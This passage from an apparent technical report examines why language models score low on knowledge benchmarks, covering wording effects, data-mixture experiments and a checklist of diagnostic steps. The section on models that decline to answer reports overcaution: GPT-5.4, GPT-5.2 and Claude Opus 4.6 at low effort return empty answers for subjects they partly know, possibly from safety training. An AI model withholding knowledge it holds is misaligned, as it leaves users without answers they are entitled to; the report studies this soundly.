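Calderon and colleagues compared models' success rates on questions worded closely to Wikipedia with their rates on everyday versions. They found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, which covered 13 models with and without thinking. However, a model can have the same success rate on both versions without getting the same facts right. Doge's results, for example, showed small changes on average but large individual ones. Frontier models are very likely more consistent than Doge's small KBC models, but developers still need to count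 how many individual answers change.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can also score low because it withholds an answer. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduced BeQu, a test in which a model receives the name of a subject and must list every fact it knows about it as triples. The test covers 100 Wikipedia subjects from each of ten domains. The prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject.

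The sources for each subject were its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Another model judged the answers on precision, the share of the tested model's statements that the sources support, and recall, the share of facts from the sources that those statements cover. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The people domain had the lowest F1 of the ten domains for all three models tested, and the events domain had the highest.

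| Model | F1, events | F1, people | Precision, people | Recall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .542 | .232 | 81.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .476 | .186 | 35.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | .172 | .042 | 42.9% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski think this suggests deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training. Without the empty lists, its recall for people would be about 20% and its F1 about .32, close to its uncorrected F1 for artifacts (.323) and locations (.330).

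The correction probably overstates GPT-5.4's knowledge, because the people it described may have been better known than those it skipped. Many biographies on Wikipedia are about obscure people, and an empty list is the correct response to a name the model does not recognise. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for subjects with the fewest statements in Wikidata and 39% for those with the most. Caution and ignorance could therefore both have contributed to the empty lists.

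People were the weakest domain for both DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, but clearly for different reasons. Abstention does not explain DeepSeek's low precision. The sources contradicted 15% of its statements about people and neither supported nor contradicted about half. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, since 20 web documents contained on average only 41% of the information found in 200 documents.

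Running the same model at different settings gives the best evidence that a model can return no answer even when it knows relevant facts. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 random subjects, and its recall was 17.2%. At high effort, it returned 15 empty lists and recall rose to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Both runs used the same weights, so the training corpus cannot explain the difference. Part of the gain may come from thinking that helped the model retrieve facts, as in WikiProfile, and part from a lower threshold for answering.

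Newer models can also be more cautious about answering than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 of .234 on 200 random subjects, compared with .417 for GPT-5.1. Its recall was only 13.5%, but its precision was 87.7%, the highest of the nine OpenAI models in that comparison. F1 more likely fell because OpenAI had made the model more cautious than because the model had lost so much knowledge.

Developers can largely avoid this problem by testing the model before its later training and ranking the answer options by log-likelihood, so the model cannot decline to answer.

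### How much added text raises the matching score

A direct test of Doge's premise would vary the amount of text on one subject, keep the rest of the training the same and measure knowledge of every subject. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, though they removed sources instead of adding them. They divided the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus, into nine groups of sources and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out one group each time. They then trained each model briefly on question answering and tested it on 27 question sets, sorted by domain. The table shows some of the changes in score relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

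| Removed source | Share of the Pile | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Other academic sources | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.2 | +0.9 |

Removing PubMed lowered the biomedical score more than removing any other source, as Doge's premise would predict. But removing web pages lowered it nearly as much. It also lowered the academic score, which rose slightly when the academic sources were removed. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that they still supply some academic information when the academic sources are gone. They recommend using as many kinds of source as possible. A developer whose model has a low biomedical score might therefore benefit from varied web pages as well as medical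 papers.

The individual figures are uncertain because the team trained each model only once. In another experiment, a light quality filter that removed 9% of C4 raised the academic score by 6.4, while a slightly stricter filter lowered it by 0.3. This difference suggests chance can change these scores by several points. Many of the questions also come with a passage to read, so the scores reflect reading ability as well as stored knowledge.

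In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) changed the mix of subjects without removing any. They trained a small classifier to sort web pages into 24 topics, then trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each on different mixtures. From the results, they predicted which mixture would work best for MMLU and HellaSwag together, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on it. For MMLU alone, the predicted mixture gave much more weight to science and technology, followed by history and health.

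The new mixture raised the average over nine tests from 51.6% to 53.7%. The largest gains were on science questions. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 70.3% on the easier part of ARC, from 34.0% to 40.6% on the harder part, and from 44.0% to 49.0% on OpenBookQA. MMLU rose only from 30.3% to 31.4%, perhaps because a model this small does little better than guessing on it. HellaSwag fell from 57.5% to 56.2%. Training was fixed at 29 billion tokens, so extra text on some topics left less room for others.

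Wettig and colleagues also changed the mix of document types, such as tutorials and question-and-answer forums, instead of the mix of topics. This raised the MMLU score to 31.7%, slightly higher than with the new mix of topics. A low score may therefore have as much to do with the types of document in the corpus as with their topics.

Newer studies use the same 24 topics, but they mainly look for training mixtures that do well on chosen targets. *Olmix* (2026) compares mixtures by their average result on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. *LinMix* (2026) tunes each mixture to one benchmark or reference corpus, using either the 24 topics or 288 combinations of topic and document type. Developers who want to raise a low score in one category also need to know how that score changes with the amount of training text about that category.

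To measure this, Lee and colleagues collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, all newer than OLMo-2's training data. They resumed pre-training the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model for 100 steps, adding text about these documents at every step. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the originals.

| Added text | Accuracy on facts |
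|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| The original documents, repeated | 37.2% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanatory rewrites | 40.3% |
| Explanatory rewrites only | 42.3% |

With the same amount of relevant text, training on rewrites of the documents (such as blog posts and textbook chapters) raised accuracy by 8 points, while repeating the originals raised it by only 3. Even with the best text, the model missed more than half the questions about documents it had just been trained on 100 times. A model can therefore score low on a subject that is well represented in its training corpus.

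In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on synthetic textbooks covering the background needed for the same documents. Accuracy on questions about that background rose from 68.6% to 72.7% in the seven-billion-parameter model and from 43.8% to 54.5% in the one-billion-parameter model.

In these experiments, adding text that closely matched the questions typically raised the score by 3 to 11 points. The models had at most seven billion parameters, so the range may not apply to frontier models, but it is still a useful guide. For example, 5★E scored 18 points lower in Entertainment than in Geography on Doge, and adding a modest amount of text on films and music would probably not have closed that gap.

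### Checks to run before collecting data

The cheapest checks come first.

1. Confirm the weakness. Check the margin of error, the answer key and the popularity of the subjects, and compare the model with others trained on different text.
2. Stop the model from declining. Use the version from before later training, or tell the finished model to guess every time, and count any refusals that remain.
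3. Reword and reverse the missed items. Note which ones the model now answers correctly.
4. Look for stored facts. Let the model think, if its developers trained it to do so, and give it the source passage up to the missing fact. Builders should save these passages when they write the items. A full WikiProfile run costs about $500 for a frontier model, so 150 facts would cost roughly $35 at the same rate.
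5. Search the corpus for the facts that are still missing. If it lacks them, new documents may help. If it already contains them many times, explanatory rewrites are a better choice than more copies. An expensive model is not needed to write them, since Lee and colleagues found that the size of the model that wrote the rewrites made no clear difference.
6. Test a larger model trained on the same corpus, if there is one. If it knows the facts, the smaller model's size is probably the main limit.
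7. Run a small trial. Continue training one copy of the model with text on the weak subject and another with the same amount of general text. Score both on new items in every category, and repeat the trial to see how much the results vary by chance.

Steps 3 and 4 give the model extra chances to guess correctly, so developers should also run them on a category where the model scored high. In both steps, developers should include items the model first answered correctly, because rewording can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

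Suppose a model misses 80 of 150 health items. The developer finds that 8 of them have faulty answer keys. The model answers 12 more correctly when it isn't allowed to decline, another 10 when they are reworded, and 30 when it can think first or is given the source passage. If the corpus already states the facts behind 12 of the remaining 20 items many times, only 8 facts are missing from it. Collecting documents that contain facts of this kind would then raise the health score by about 5 points at most, even if the model learned all 8.
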